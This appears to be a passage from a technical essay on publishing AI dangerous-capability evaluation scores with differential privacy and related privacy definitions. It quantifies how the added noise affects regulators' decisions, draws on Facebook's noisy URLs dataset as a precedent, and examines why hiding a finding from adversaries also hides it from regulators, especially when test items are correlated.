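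Publishing a long test's results by topic also makes each score as noisy as a short test's. If an evaluator divides 280 questions into 14 topics of 20 and publishes a score for each, every topic score gets 7 points of noise at ε = 1. A regulator who cares about one topic, such as acquiring materials for a weapon, in effect has a 20-question test.

### Ten runs of each task

Models do not always give the same answer twice, so the UK AI Security Institute generally repeats each task ten times per model. An evaluator could make the loss of accuracy look smaller by treating each run, rather than each question, as the protected record. With ten repeats, the 280-question test has 2,800 runs, so changing one record moves the score by at most 0.036 points, and the noise at ε = 1 falls from 0.5 points to 0.05.

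Protecting single runs requires less noise only because it protects less. An adversary who wants to know whether the model can answer question 47 cares about all ten runs of that question. By group privacy, ε = 1 for one run becomes ε = 10 for ten, which allows the adversary's odds to grow by a factor of about 22,000. Suppose the adversary knows every other result and is trying to tell ten successes on question 47 from ten failures. The two possible totals differ by 10, while the noise has a scale of 1, so choosing whichever total is closer to the published one would be right 99.7% of the time.

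To give the question as a whole ε = 1, the evaluator would have to set ε = 0.1 for each run, and the noise would be back at 0.5 points. It is simpler to make the item the record from the start, with all its runs included. (Items that test the same skill raise the same difficulty on a larger scale.)

In *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020) discuss the same choice for data about people. They regard protecting a user's individual actions on a website as a compromise for cases where protecting whole users isn't feasible. An evaluator with 280 items doesn't need this compromise, because protecting whole items adds only half a point of error.

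Repeated runs make the score itself more accurate by averaging out the model's inconsistency, but they can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of questions. If a model always solves some questions and always fails the rest, ten runs have the same sampling error as one.

### Thirty scores from the same questions

So far the evaluator has published one score. The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 systems, and a regulator following the trend would want a score for each.

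If the record is one model's result on one item, each score still needs only 0.5 points of noise. If the record is an item's whole row in the grid, all 30 scores share one privacy budget. With a total of ε = 1, basic composition leaves ε = 1/30 for each score, so the noise has a scale of 30 questions and a standard deviation of 42 questions, or 15 points.

The privacy budget could cover five scores before the noise added to each exceeded the sampling error. With 30 scores, the regulator in the original example makes the wrong decision 32% of the time.

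Gaussian noise is more accurate than Laplace noise with this many scores. Changing one item's row can move each of the 30 counts by 1. Laplace noise must be scaled to the sum of those changes, 30, while Gaussian noise is scaled to the square root of the sum of their squares, √30, or about 5.5. In exchange, the evaluator accepts a small δ, here 0.00001.

The amount of noise required also depends on how the privacy loss is calculated. Kifer and colleagues note that adding up the values of ε often overstates the true loss. For Gaussian noise, the usual formula for converting from zero-concentrated differential privacy gives a standard deviation of 9.6 points per score, but an exact calculation gives 7.3 points for the same guarantee.

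| Release from 280 questions, total ε = 1 | Noise on each score | Wrong calls (true score 65%, threshold 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| One score, Laplace noise | 0.5 points | 4.2% |
| 30 scores, Laplace noise, basic composition | 15 points | 32% |
| 30 scores, Gaussian noise, usual conversion | 9.6 points | 31% |
| 30 scores, Gaussian noise, exact calculation | 7.3 points | 26% |

Halving the noise helps the regulator less than one might expect, partly because Laplace noise is often close to zero. For a single score, the Gaussian option is worse, with 3.7 questions of noise compared with 1.4 for Laplace. It does as well as Laplace only once there are about seven scores.

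The noise reduces accuracy most when a regulator compares two models. When both models answer the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, so some of the sampling error cancels in the difference, but noise added independently to each score does not. If each score has 15 points of noise, the difference has 21 points, and a model that really solves 10 percentage points more of the questions would get the lower score nearly 30% of the time.

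The noise obscures long trends less. If the evaluator released the 30 scores at even intervals over two years, the slope of a straight line fitted to them would have a standard error of about 5 points a year. A regulator could still see capabilities rising by 20 points a year, but could not tell whether the latest model was better than the one before.

An evaluator can limit the loss of accuracy by writing new questions as the privacy budget runs out, which also helps against contamination, or by publishing fewer breakdowns. A larger total ε would work too, but 30 scores at ε = 1 each bring the total to 30, which makes the formal guarantee for an item's row close to meaningless.

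### Facebook's noisy dataset

No evaluator has yet published dangerous-capability scores with differential privacy, so evidence about how much noise users will tolerate has to come from its other uses. One of the larger experiments began in February 2020, when Facebook (2020) announced a dataset for outside researchers studying misinformation and elections. It counts how often people viewed, clicked, shared or otherwise reacted to web links on Facebook, broken down by month, country, age and gender, and for US users by estimated political leaning. King and Persily report in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that the first version covered 38 million links and held more than 10 trillion numbers.

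King and Persily had set up Social Science One, the academic partnership that approved researchers for access. They expected the release to take two months, but it took twenty, mostly because of negotiations over how Facebook interpreted privacy law. They thought that aggregating the data, vetting researchers and auditing their analyses already gave enough protection. Facebook disagreed, and King and Persily came to see differential privacy as "a technological solution to a political problem". This may be the most relevant part of the precedent for AI, because a developer that refuses to release exact scores might agree to release noisy ones. A regulator should then compare the noisy scores with having no scores.

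Kifer and colleagues, some of whom Facebook had retained as privacy advisers, explain that the design protected a single action by a user, with ε small enough that 99% of users would get protection close to that of a user-level guarantee. Facebook added Gaussian noise to every count and left impossible values unchanged, including negative ones, because raising negative counts to zero would have pushed averages upward. An evaluator would face the same choice if noise turned a score of 19 out of 20 into 104%. Lowering it to 100% wouldn't weaken the privacy guarantee, but it would bias any average that included it.

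The noise was large for any single link. *Cracking Open the European Newsfeed* (Rossi, Giglietto and Marino, 2023) gives its standard deviation as 14 for each count of shares and 2,228 for each count of views. The noise in a total is that figure multiplied by the square root of the number of cells added together. One link's shares in one country and month are split across 21 cells (seven age groups by three gender categories), so the total has noise of about 64 shares, which makes a link with 100 shares hard to tell from one with none. For a news site with a million shares across 10,000 links, the noise is about 6,400 shares, or 0.6%.

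Researchers therefore had very different experiences with the dataset. *Uncovering the structure of the French media ecosystem* (2021) treats the noise as low enough to reliably estimate the popularity of whole news sources. *Measuring the Ideology of Audiences for Web Links and Domains* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2023) estimates the political leaning of each site's audience, and its estimates had correlations above 0.87 with earlier measures when there was enough activity. But Buntain told Robinson, in *Cracking the Privacy Code* (2023), that noise might swamp the signal in the vast majority of the dataset and that Facebook needed to revisit its protections.

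King and Persily had predicted that in most situations using the noisy data would be like having a large sample instead of the full data. That seems right for big totals but wrong for most individual links. In *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024) started from the 2,629 most-viewed sites, about 1% of the total, and gave the noise as a reason for leaving out the rest. Those sites accounted for over 77% of US views, so the loss was modest for a study of popular news, but it would have been much greater for someone looking for a small disinformation campaign.

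Guaranteeing privacy also limited how many questions Meta, Facebook's parent company, could answer about the data. Its *URL Shares FAQ* says that many researchers asked for basic summaries, such as deciles for each variable, and that Meta could not satisfy all these requests. Meta used access controls as well as noise. Approved researchers could download a smaller version of the dataset, but they had to analyse the fuller one on Meta's own platform.

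### Correcting for the noise

Even when noise averages zero, calculations based on noisy figures can be systematically wrong. Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, warn that the noise can weaken or exaggerate a relationship, reverse its sign, or make an estimate seem more certain than it is. They adapted existing methods for handling measurement error to produce valid descriptive statistics and linear regressions, though with larger standard errors, and released free software for doing this.

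The simplest case shows how such a correction works. Suppose a researcher uses published scores to predict something else about 30 models, such as how often criminals misuse them. Noise in the scores shrinks the estimated slope by a factor of

variance of the true scores / (variance of the true scores + variance of the noise)

When a regression uses the noisy scores as a predictor, and the true scores and the noise both have a standard deviation of 15 points, the estimated slope is half its real size. The researcher can correct this by doubling the slope, but only if the evaluator has published the noise's variance. Doubling the slope also doubles its standard error. When the score is the outcome, as in a trend over time, the noise makes the slope less certain but does not shrink it.

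Differential privacy lets a regulator correct for the noise because its protection does not depend on keeping the method secret. An evaluator can publish ε, the sensitivity and the type of noise without weakening that protection. If the evaluator instead rounded or blurred its scores by a private rule, the regulator could not make this correction.

The corrections don't cover every statistic. Fraxanet and colleagues needed weighted averages with noise in the denominator, for which no exact formula was available, so they checked that their totals were far larger than the noise. Their signal-to-noise ratios were above 100,000, while Buntain and colleagues had found that 16 was enough for reliable estimates of ideology.

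A correction accounts only for the error that the publisher has declared. In September 2021 it emerged that Facebook's dataset was missing data from US users with no assigned political leaning, who accounted for more than half of the engagement. Researchers had already been using it. Fraxanet and colleagues report that Facebook apparently corrected the data afterwards, but handling the privacy noise carefully would not have fixed an analysis done before then.

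If an evaluator has a few hundred items and publishes a handful of scores, hiding single items at ε = 1 barely reduces the accuracy of what the regulator sees. The loss becomes large only if the items are reused heavily, ε is very small, or the unit of protection is larger, such as a whole company. It is otherwise small because one item hardly affects the score. But if the regulator can still see that the model scored about 65%, so can everyone else who reads the published result.

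## Can noise hide the finding itself?

Computer scientists developed differential privacy so that people could still learn general facts from private records. It therefore hides what one record contributes, but not facts about the whole dataset. In *Attribute Privacy*, Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2021) give the example of a differentially private study showing that smokers are more likely to have lung disease. If an insurer then raises the premium of a participant it knows to be a smoker, the study has harmed that person. But it would have done the same harm if they had not taken part, because the result hardly depends on any one participant.

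Medical studies are done to find facts like this one. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the equivalent fact might be that a model outperforms experts at troubleshooting virology experiments, and that finding may be what the evaluator wants to hide.

### A gap 40 times as large as the noise

If two models score 50% and 70% on a 280-question test, they solve 140 and 196 questions, a difference of 56. When the evaluator protects single items at ε = 1, the guarantee between these two totals weakens to ε = 56. One model could then be up to e^56 times more likely than the other to get a particular published score. This bound is about 2 followed by 24 zeros, which is too large to limit anything in practice.

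The noise has a standard deviation of 1.41 questions, and the gap between the two models' scores is about 40 times that. If a reader tells the models apart by checking whether the published score is above 60%, the noise would cause a wrong answer less than once in a trillion times. Sampling error is much more likely to cause a mistake. If 50% and 70% are the models' true scores, rather than their results on these particular questions, the reader would still be wrong less than once in 1,000 times.

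Longer tests make the finding easier to see, because the gap in the number of correct answers grows with the length of the test while the noise stays the same size. With 20 tasks, the gap between scores of 50% and 70% is 4 tasks, which is less than three times the standard deviation of the noise. With 1,000 questions, the gap is 200 questions, or about 141 times the standard deviation.

An evaluator could add enough noise to hide the gap. To restore a guarantee of ε = 1 between these two models, it would have to set ε for each item at 1/56, which means adding noise with a standard deviation of 79 questions, or 28 percentage points. A reader could then tell the two models apart only 70% of the time. But a regulator with a threshold of 60%, looking at a model whose true score is 65%, would make the wrong decision 39% of the time, compared with 4.2% when ε is 1 for each item.

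### The regulator and the adversary read the same page

Perhaps protecting items is the wrong approach, and the evaluator should apply the guarantee directly to the finding. The secret is then a single bit: the model is either above the threshold or below it. A release M meets the guarantee if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr(M ∈ S | above) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M ∈ S | below)

and the same holds with "above" and "below" swapped.

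Consider a reader who starts from even odds. By Bayes' rule, as with a single record, the reader's odds after seeing any output are at most e^ε to 1. So the likelier answer has a probability of at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

A reader's best guess is whichever verdict is more likely given the published output. For every possible output, that guess has at most an e^ε/(1 + e^ε) chance of being right, so no reader can be right more often than that overall. An evaluator can reach this limit exactly by using randomised response, which means publishing the true verdict with that probability and the opposite verdict otherwise.

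A regulator who needs to be right 95% of the time needs e^ε to be at least 0.95/0.05 = 19, so ε must be at least ln 19, or about 2.94. The bound then also allows an adversary reading the same page to be right 95% of the time. If the evaluator chooses ε = 1 instead, both the regulator and the adversary can be right at most 73% of the time.

An adversary who starts with the same beliefs as the regulator can copy the regulator's decision rule and be right exactly as often. This applies to any public release, whatever kind of noise the evaluator uses.

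When the finding itself is the secret, the limit on statistical tests applies to the regulator too. As *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy* (2025) states the limit, a test that raises false alarms with probability α can detect true cases with probability at most e^ε × α.

It might seem that a regulator with better background information could manage with a smaller ε. Let m be the share of dangerous models that the regulator misses, and f the share of safe models that it wrongly flags. The limit on tests gives two constraints:

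1 − m ≤ e^ε × f  and  1 − f ≤ e^ε × m

If a share p of all models is dangerous, the regulator's average error is pm + (1 − p)f. This is linear in m and f, so its minimum is at a corner of the region that the constraints allow. The corners correspond to flagging every model, flagging none, and having m and f both equal to 1/(1 + e^ε). The regulator's accuracy therefore cannot exceed the larger of e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and its accuracy without the release. A regulator that could already be right 80% of the time by guessing would still need an ε of at least 2.94 to reach 95%.

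An evaluator can avoid the bound by privately giving the regulator the exact results, but then secrecy, rather than noise, protects the finding.

### Pufferfish: naming the secret in advance

Several research groups have written privacy definitions for facts about a whole dataset. The bound still applies under these definitions when the regulator and the adversary want the same fact. The definitions are more useful for working out what must be given up to hide one fact while publishing another.

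One starting point is the framework that Kifer and Machanavajjhala (2014) introduced in *Pufferfish*, which lets experts in a field write rigorous privacy definitions for their own data. The experts have to specify:

- the secrets, which are statements that may be true of the data, such as "the model's true score is above 60%";
- the secret pairs, which are the statements that an adversary should not be able to tell apart, such as "above 60%" and "below 60%";
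- the distributions, which are the ways the data might have arisen, given what an adversary could reasonably believe.

A method M is then ε-Pufferfish private if, for every secret pair (s, s′), every distribution θ that gives both secrets some chance of being true, and every output w,

Pr(M = w | s, θ) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M = w | s′, θ)

As a result, the adversary's odds on s against s′ can grow by at most a factor of e^ε. The formula resembles the one for differential privacy, but here the probability covers the randomness of both the data and the noise. An adversary's uncertainty about the data can therefore provide some of the protection. Ordinary differential privacy is roughly the special case in which the secrets concern single records and the distributions are almost unrestricted.

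*Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (Song, Wang and Chaudhuri, 2016) gives a general method, the Wasserstein mechanism. The evaluator first works out how the statistic would be distributed if s were true and if s′ were true. It then finds the way of shifting probability to turn one distribution into the other that minimizes the greatest distance any of the probability moves. The largest such distance over all pairs (s, s′) and all assumed data distributions, W, replaces sensitivity, and the evaluator adds Laplace noise of scale W/ε. In the paper's example of counting flu cases in a group whose members infect one another, the noise scale is 2/ε, while group privacy would require 4/ε.

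Assumptions about the data do not let the method add less noise when the secret is a capability finding, because the published statistic measures the secret itself. Suppose the secret pair is "the true score is 50%" and "the true score is 70%", and the evaluator assumes that the 280 answers are independent. W is about 58 questions, slightly more than the 56 that separate the two average totals, because the two distributions differ in shape as well as position. At ε = 1, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points.

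W can also be hard to calculate because it may require checking an enormous number of pairs. *Noise Reduction for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) describes an equivalent calibration that is much easier to compute.

A bigger problem is that a Pufferfish guarantee can hold for each release separately but fail for several releases together. In an example adapted from *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026), the evaluator publishes two complete tables of results, one real and one invented, with the table for a model above the threshold always on the left. The evaluator draws the invented table at random from the results likely for a model on the other side of the threshold. A reader cannot tell which table is real, so the odds on the finding do not change and the formal privacy loss is zero. A month later the evaluator publishes the real table again with a newly invented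 one. The reader can see which table is repeated, and so learns the finding and every individual result.

The definition permits publishing results this way, although nobody would do it and Bai and colleagues call their examples pathological. They found that neither adding more secrets nor adding similar distributions reliably fixed the problem. They also proved that for the losses to add up, and to keep adding up after readers process the outputs, each dataset in which the secret is true needs a counterpart in which it is false, and the counterpart must produce every output with nearly the same probability. This is the kind of inequality that defines differential privacy, so an evaluator that wants to publish more than once again needs to add noise.

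### Attribute privacy

Zhang and colleagues applied Pufferfish to facts about a whole column of data, and they distinguish two kinds of secret. Dataset attribute privacy protects a property of the data someone holds. For example, a hospital might want to hide what fraction of its patients have a disease, even though everyone knows how common the disease is in the general population. Distributional attribute privacy protects the process that produced the data, such as how well a new drug works. In an evaluation, the first secret would be the model's score on these 280 questions, and the second would be its true score. Regulators and adversaries both care mostly about the true score.

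For dataset secrets they propose adding normally distributed noise with variance

(cΔ/ε)² − V

Here Δ is the greatest change in the statistic's expected value when the secret changes, c is √(2 ln(1.25/δ)), and V is how much the statistic varies when the secret is fixed. This natural variation counts towards the protection, so if the formula gives zero or less, the evaluator can publish the exact statistic.

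The loss of accuracy from adding noise depends heavily on what the evaluator is willing to assume. In one example, an analyst wants to publish how many of four people have a harmless trait while hiding how many have a sensitive one. The analyst assumes that each person's chance of having the harmless trait lies within a certain range, whether or not the person has the sensitive trait.

| Assumed chance of the harmless trait | Scale of the noise at ε = 1 |
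|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 1 |
| 30% to 70% | 2 |
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 4 |
| No assumption (group privacy) | 4 |

Even in the first row, where the two traits are almost unrelated, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 on a count that ranges from 0 to 4. The reduction in noise disappears as the assumptions weaken. An evaluator that wrongly assumed a weak relationship would add too little noise and could not detect the mistake from the published figure.

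### Summary statistic privacy

In *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) consider a company that wants to share a dataset while hiding one summary of it, such as its mean. They point out that the usual differential privacy methods are badly suited to this. If the company adds noise with an average of zero to every value, the average of the released values is still an unbiased estimate of the true mean, and an accurate one if the dataset is large.

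They also explain why definitions in the style of differential privacy can require so much noise here. To hide a mean, such a definition requires the releases to look alike for any two datasets with different means. Those datasets may also differ in many other ways, such as how spread out their values are, so the noise has to hide those differences too.

The paper uses a simpler definition, in which the privacy of a release is the probability that the best possible attacker guesses the secret to within a chosen tolerance. (The paper calls this tolerance ε, which is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy.) It measures the loss of accuracy as distortion, the greatest distance between the original and released distributions. For a test score, this is the greatest error in the score.

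Lin and colleagues recommend binning instead of adding random noise. The evaluator divides the possible values of the secret into bins and publishes the midpoint of the bin that contains the true value. Suppose an attacker considers all scores from 0% to 100% equally likely, and the evaluator uses bins 20 points wide. A true score of 65% would be published as 70%. The attacker could guess the true score to within 2 points only 20% of the time, and the published score would never be off by more than 10 points. Lin and colleagues prove that no method can achieve this level of privacy with a distortion of 8 points or less, and that binning produces less than twice the smallest possible distortion.

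These bins hide the exact score, but everyone can still see that the model scored at least 60%, which is the finding. Whether the finding is hidden depends more on where the edges of the bins are than on how wide the bins are. To hide it, the evaluator would have to use a bin that straddles the threshold, such as 50% to 70%, and then the regulator wouldn't know which side the model was on either.

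In experiments, Lin and colleagues hid the average number of views in a dataset of 117,277 Wikipedia pages, and the 95th percentile of internet traffic among a US broadband provider's customers. For a given level of privacy, binning generally distorted the data less than differential privacy, attribute privacy or a related method. For the Wikipedia average, binning matched the theoretical best. They warn that a fair comparison is hard because the other methods offer different guarantees.

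Their definition has no rule for adding up losses over several releases, because readers can combine releases to narrow down a score. If an evaluator publishes one report with a bin of 60% to 80% and another with a bin of 50% to 70%, readers know the score is between 60% and 70%.

### Statistic maximal leakage

In *Statistic Maximal Leakage*, Wang, Lin and Fanti (2024) propose a measure of leakage that does not depend on what an attacker believed beforehand. They divide the best attacker's chance of guessing the secret after the release by the best chance before it. The leakage is the logarithm of that ratio, for whichever starting beliefs make it largest. Zero leakage means that the release does not help anyone guess the secret, and the leakage from several releases is at most the sum of their separate leakages.

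With logarithms to base 2, a finding with two possible values can leak at most one bit, because the release can at most double the chance of guessing it correctly, from 50% to 100%. For a regulator who starts from even odds and needs to be right 95% of the time, the release must raise that chance by a factor of 1.9, which means leaking at least 0.93 bits. A release accurate enough for this regulator therefore reveals almost all the information in the finding.

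The recommended method again uses bins, but it releases a randomly chosen dataset whose secret lies in the middle of the bin. If the secret has s possible values and each bin holds I of them, the leakage is the logarithm of the number of bins, which is s/I rounded up to a whole number. If the finding has only two possible values, they can either share a bin, which gives the regulator no information about the finding, or have separate bins, which publishes the finding outright.

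The method works much better when readers want to learn something other than the secret from the data. Wang and colleagues tested it on census records for 48,842 people. The secret was the difference between the shares of white and non-white people with high incomes, and the task was to predict which individuals had high incomes. A program trained on the original data ranked a random high earner above a random low earner 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guesswork. This figure was still about 75% with zero leakage about the secret, and close to 89% with a leakage of 2.

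They attribute this to the choice of secret, which was only loosely related to the task. The evaluator also has to know which combinations of characteristics are possible. When the researchers left 10 real combinations off the list, accuracy at a leakage of 4 fell from 87% to 76%.

Results on the same census data were far worse under attribute privacy. When Wang and colleagues used randomised response and measured privacy loss by this definition, distortion stayed at its maximum until the loss exceeded 44,320. For comparison, even a loss of 20 is a very weak guarantee in differential privacy.

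### When the two readers want different things

The bound applies when a regulator and an adversary want to know the same thing. The census experiment suggests the best reply, which is that they may often want to know different things. In *Pufferfish Privacy*, Nuradha and Goldfeld (2022) give the example of a company that wants to publish the average salary in each department while hiding whether more than a certain number of employees got a raise. In an evaluation, the regulator may need only a verdict on the whole test, while the adversary wants to know which tasks the model can help with.

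The reply works if the published statistic has nearly the same distribution whatever the secret is. ε can then be small for the adversary's secret even though the regulator's answer is exact. Zhang and colleagues show that the evaluator needs no noise if the statistic and the secret are independent. In one of their examples, a school can publish the exact number of students taller than 5'6" without exposing the distribution of family incomes, because height and income are only weakly connected. If the school instead counts tall students with high SAT scores, it has to add noise, because those scores are closely tied to income.

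A capability test falls somewhere between these cases, because the overall verdict depends a little on every topic. Suppose the 280 questions cover 14 topics with 20 questions each. On each topic, the model is equally likely to be strong, with a true score of 80%, or weak, with a true score of 40%, independently of the other topics. The adversary wants to know whether the model is strong on one particular topic, and the regulator wants to know whether the model solved more than 60% of all the questions.

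| What the evaluator publishes | How often the adversary is right about the topic |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Overall verdict, exact | 60% |
| Overall verdict from a noisy total, ε = 1 | 60% |
| Topic score, exact | 97% |
| Topic score with noise, ε = 1 | 95% |

Here the regulator gets an exact answer about the test while the adversary gains only 10 percentage points of accuracy, so the release escapes the bound. Nearly all of the protection comes from the choice of statistic. Publishing the verdict instead of the topic score reduces the adversary's accuracy from 97% to 60%, while adding noise to the topic score reduces it only to 95%. Adding noise to the total before comparing it with the threshold makes almost no difference.

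The same is true of single questions. If an adversary knows that a model has a 60% chance of solving each question, an exact verdict of "above the threshold" should raise their estimate of the chance that it solved question 47 from 60% to only about 62%. Noise still helps against an adversary who knows all the other results. If the model solved exactly 168 of the other 279 questions, an exact verdict would reveal whether it solved the last one.

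The Frontier Model Forum's brief already allows this kind of choice by letting researchers publish little more than an overall risk level, though it doesn't call this a privacy method.

The two readers' interests can converge again in several ways. A narrow test may cover only one topic, so its verdict is what an adversary wants to know. If a model passes a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, people seeking that help know which model to ask and what to ask it for. A verdict can also be too extreme to hide much. If an evaluator announces that a model solved more than 95% of the 280 questions, the model failed at most 13 of them, which leaves little room for a weak topic. Finally, an evaluator that publishes a separate verdict for each of the 14 topics has published the breakdown. If every verdict uses the same 60% threshold, the adversary is right about each topic 97% of the time.

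A regulator checking a developer's claim also needs details beyond the verdict, such as which tasks the model failed. An adversary would want much the same details, and if the evaluator publishes them, the bound applies again.

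## What happens when evaluation results depend on one another?

The 14-topic example assumed that a model strong on one topic is no more likely to be strong on another. If a single ability determined the results on all 14 topics, the overall verdict would reveal every one of them. Real results usually fall between these extremes. Dependence also matters for single items, because ε limits what an adversary can infer about one result only if they already know the other results or believe those results are unrelated to it.

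### Where the dependence comes from

Test writers often make several versions of a task by changing the organism, the software or the wording, and a model that can do one version can usually do the others. Results from repeated runs of the same task are even more closely related, and results from the steps of a cyber range also depend on one another.

Developers also test successive checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Most answers probably stay the same from one checkpoint to the next. Suppose an evaluator publishes a noisy score for each of five checkpoints, each at ε = 1, and treats every result as a separate record. If the model got the same result on question 47 every time, the five scores together protect that result only at ε = 5, a much weaker guarantee.

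Dependence is hardest to see when it comes from a shared ability. The ability to plan over many steps, for example, may determine the results of dozens of items with different topics and formats, and the evaluator's grid doesn't label those items as related.

### No free lunch

Kifer and Machanavajjhala proved in 2011 that no method can guarantee both privacy and usefulness without assumptions about how the data arose and what the adversary knows. Machanavajjhala's 2012 lecture on the result, *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, uses a very weak test of usefulness, which a method passes if readers can reliably tell a few possible datasets apart by its output. If a method passes, then for a secret with the same number of possible answers, the data could have arisen in a way that leaves the adversary guessing at random before the release and almost certain of the answer after it.

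For example, suppose an adversary knows that a model answering 280 questions either has a certain skill, in which case it solved question 47 and 189 others, or lacks it, in which case it failed question 47 and solved 90 others. The two cases are equally likely before the count is published. A noisy count at ε = 1 easily separates a total of 190 from a total of 90, so it reveals the result of question 47, even though the noise is large enough to hide the one point that question 47 adds to the total.

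One of the lecture's examples is a small table of counts, which could look like this in an evaluation.

| Items solved | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Exact total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Biology | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Exact total | 4 | 10 | 14 |

Suppose the developer has already published the exact totals, and a government institute now publishes the four inner counts with Laplace noise at ε = 1. A reader can estimate the count of 8 from its own noisy figure, by subtracting either neighbouring noisy count from 10, or by adding 6 to the noisy count in the opposite corner. Averaging these four independent estimates cuts the standard deviation of the error from 1.41 to 0.71. If exact totals link a larger set of counts so that any one of them determines the rest, a reader gets as many estimates of each count as there are counts and can recover the whole table quite precisely.

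The institute added the right amount of noise for its definition of neighbours, which are tables that differ in a single result. But two neighbours cannot both match the exact totals, so a reader who knows the totals can always rule out at least one of them. Machanavajjhala points out that organisations sometimes have to publish exact totals for legal or contractual reasons.

A guarantee that held under every possible kind of dependence would have to make all datasets look alike, even those of a model that solved every question and a model that solved none. For 280 questions at ε = 1, Laplace noise would need a standard deviation of 396 questions, or 141 percentage points.

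### How much more an adversary can infer

Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, measured what happens between full independence and perfect dependence. They define ν as the limit on how far an adversary's odds on one record can move:

odds after the release ≤ e^ν × odds before the release

If the records are independent, ν equals ε, but it can be larger when they are correlated. In one example, a database contains Athena and an identical twin whose record always matches hers. The twins' records cannot differ, so the adversary only has to tell whether both are 0 or both are 1. By group privacy, ν for Athena is 2ε, and with n identical records it is nε.

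Ordinary Laplace noise can cause this worst case. Ghosh and Kleinberg proved that no ε-differentially private method leaks more about a record than Laplace noise on the total does, provided that a 1 in one record never makes a 1 in another less likely, whatever the rest contain. They also gave an exact formula for the leakage. The table uses this formula to show the leakage for two versions of a task at ε = 1, for a model that has an even chance of solving each.

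| How often the two versions have the same result | ν for one result | Greatest certainty, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 1 | 73% |
| 70% | 1.37 | 80% |
| 90% | 1.78 | 86% |
| 100% | 2 | 88% |

Larger families leak more, but imperfect copies leak much less than perfect ones. Suppose ten items test one skill, which the model is equally likely to have or lack. Each result matches the skill 90% of the time, and the adversary knows every result outside the family. At ε = 1, the formula gives ν = 3.19 for one item, so the adversary's odds can grow by a factor of about 24, compared with about 22,000 for ten perfect copies. The factor is smaller for imperfect copies because even someone certain that the model had the skill would have some doubt about any one item.

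The skill itself is much more exposed than the result on question 47. In the same example, the odds that the model has the skill can grow by a factor of about 2,300, and someone planning misuse probably cares more about the skill than about that one question.

When evaluation results depend on one another, noise strong enough to stop an adversary who knows 279 of the 280 results may not stop one who knows none. *Impact of Prior Knowledge and Data Correlation on Privacy Leakage* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two yes-or-no records. A database publishes their sum with noise added, the published figure is 2, and the adversary starts with even odds on the first record. At ε = 1, an adversary who knows neither record becomes 88% sure that the first is a "yes" if the two records always match, and 73% sure if they are independent. If the records are always opposite, the true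 sum is always 1 and the adversary learns nothing. An adversary who already knows the second record learns nothing new if the records always match or are always opposite, because they could work out the first record before the release.

Opposite results are probably rarer in evaluations than matching ones, but they could occur if an agent had to split a fixed budget of time or money among its tasks.

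### What the definition limits

Several papers conclude from examples like Athena's that differential privacy implicitly assumes independent records. Its inventors have denied this. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2019) argues that the two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about what the definition is for. Differential privacy limits a record's effect on the output, even when records depend on one another, but it does not limit what someone can infer about the record from the output. That inference depends on everything associated with the record.

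The difference is between changing a value and observing it. The usual notation for setting a value by intervention, leaving its causes alone, is "do". For a record D and an output O, differential privacy guarantees that

Pr(O = o | do(D = d)) ≤ e^ε × Pr(O = o | do(D = d′))

Tschantz and colleagues prove that requiring this for every record and every possible distribution of the data is equivalent to differential privacy. The version without "do", which compares observing D = d with observing D = d′, follows only under an extra assumption, such as independence.

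In one example, Ada and her son Byron both join a survey about a genetic disease. Changing the answer on Ada's form would change only one record, and ε would limit the effect on the published result. But if Ada's genes had been different, Byron's might have been too. Her genes affect the result through both records, so the effect can be twice as large.

An evaluator could similarly change question 47 from solved to failed in the results grid. This would barely affect the published score, even if the other results were perfect copies of that one, because the edit would change only that entry. But if further training removed the skill behind question 47, the results for all ten questions in its family might change.

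Tschantz and colleagues conclude that the causal reading suits a single person deciding whether to take part in a survey, while the reading about inference suits the participants as a group. Someone deciding whether to join an uplift study therefore has good reason to care about the causal guarantee.

A publisher deciding whether to release a score at all needs the reading about inference, because it wants to know what readers could work out about the model. If the test has nine near-copies of question 47, the fact that readers could have worked out nearly the same thing without that question does little to reassure the publisher. This reading requires some assumption about dependence, because Kifer and Machanavajjhala's theorem rules out a useful guarantee without one.

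Under the causal reading, differential privacy still gives the evaluator a narrower guarantee. Adding one more hazardous question to the test will make little difference to how much the published score reveals, as long as the text of the question stays secret.

### 280 questions in 28 families

Suppose the 280 questions in the earlier test are 28 families of ten near-copies, and the model always solves or fails a whole family together. Changing one family's result then changes the total by 10. Protecting a family at ε = 1 therefore requires Laplace noise with a scale of 10, ten times the scale needed to protect a single question. The standard deviation of the noise rises from 0.5 to 5 percentage points.

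The score is also less accurate than it looks, because the test contains only 28 independent pieces of information. For a true score of 65%, the sampling error is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 28) = 0.090

or 9.0 points, compared with 2.9 for 280 independent questions. An evaluator who overlooked the families would report a 95% confidence interval of about 6 points either side of the score, when it should be about 18. A regulator with a threshold of 60% would make the wrong decision 29% of the time, even without any added noise, instead of 4%.

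Near-copies may not give identical results. If ρ is the correlation between two results in the same family, then by a standard formula from survey sampling, the sampling error for families of ten is √(1 + 9ρ) times as large as it would be if the results were independent. The table treats scores as continuous, as before, and uses the same true score and threshold.

| Correlation within a family | Equivalent number of independent questions | Sampling error | Wrong calls, exact score | Wrong calls, family protected at ε = 1 |
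|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 280 | 2.9 points | 4% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 100 | 4.8 points | 15% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 51 | 6.7 points | 23% | 27% |
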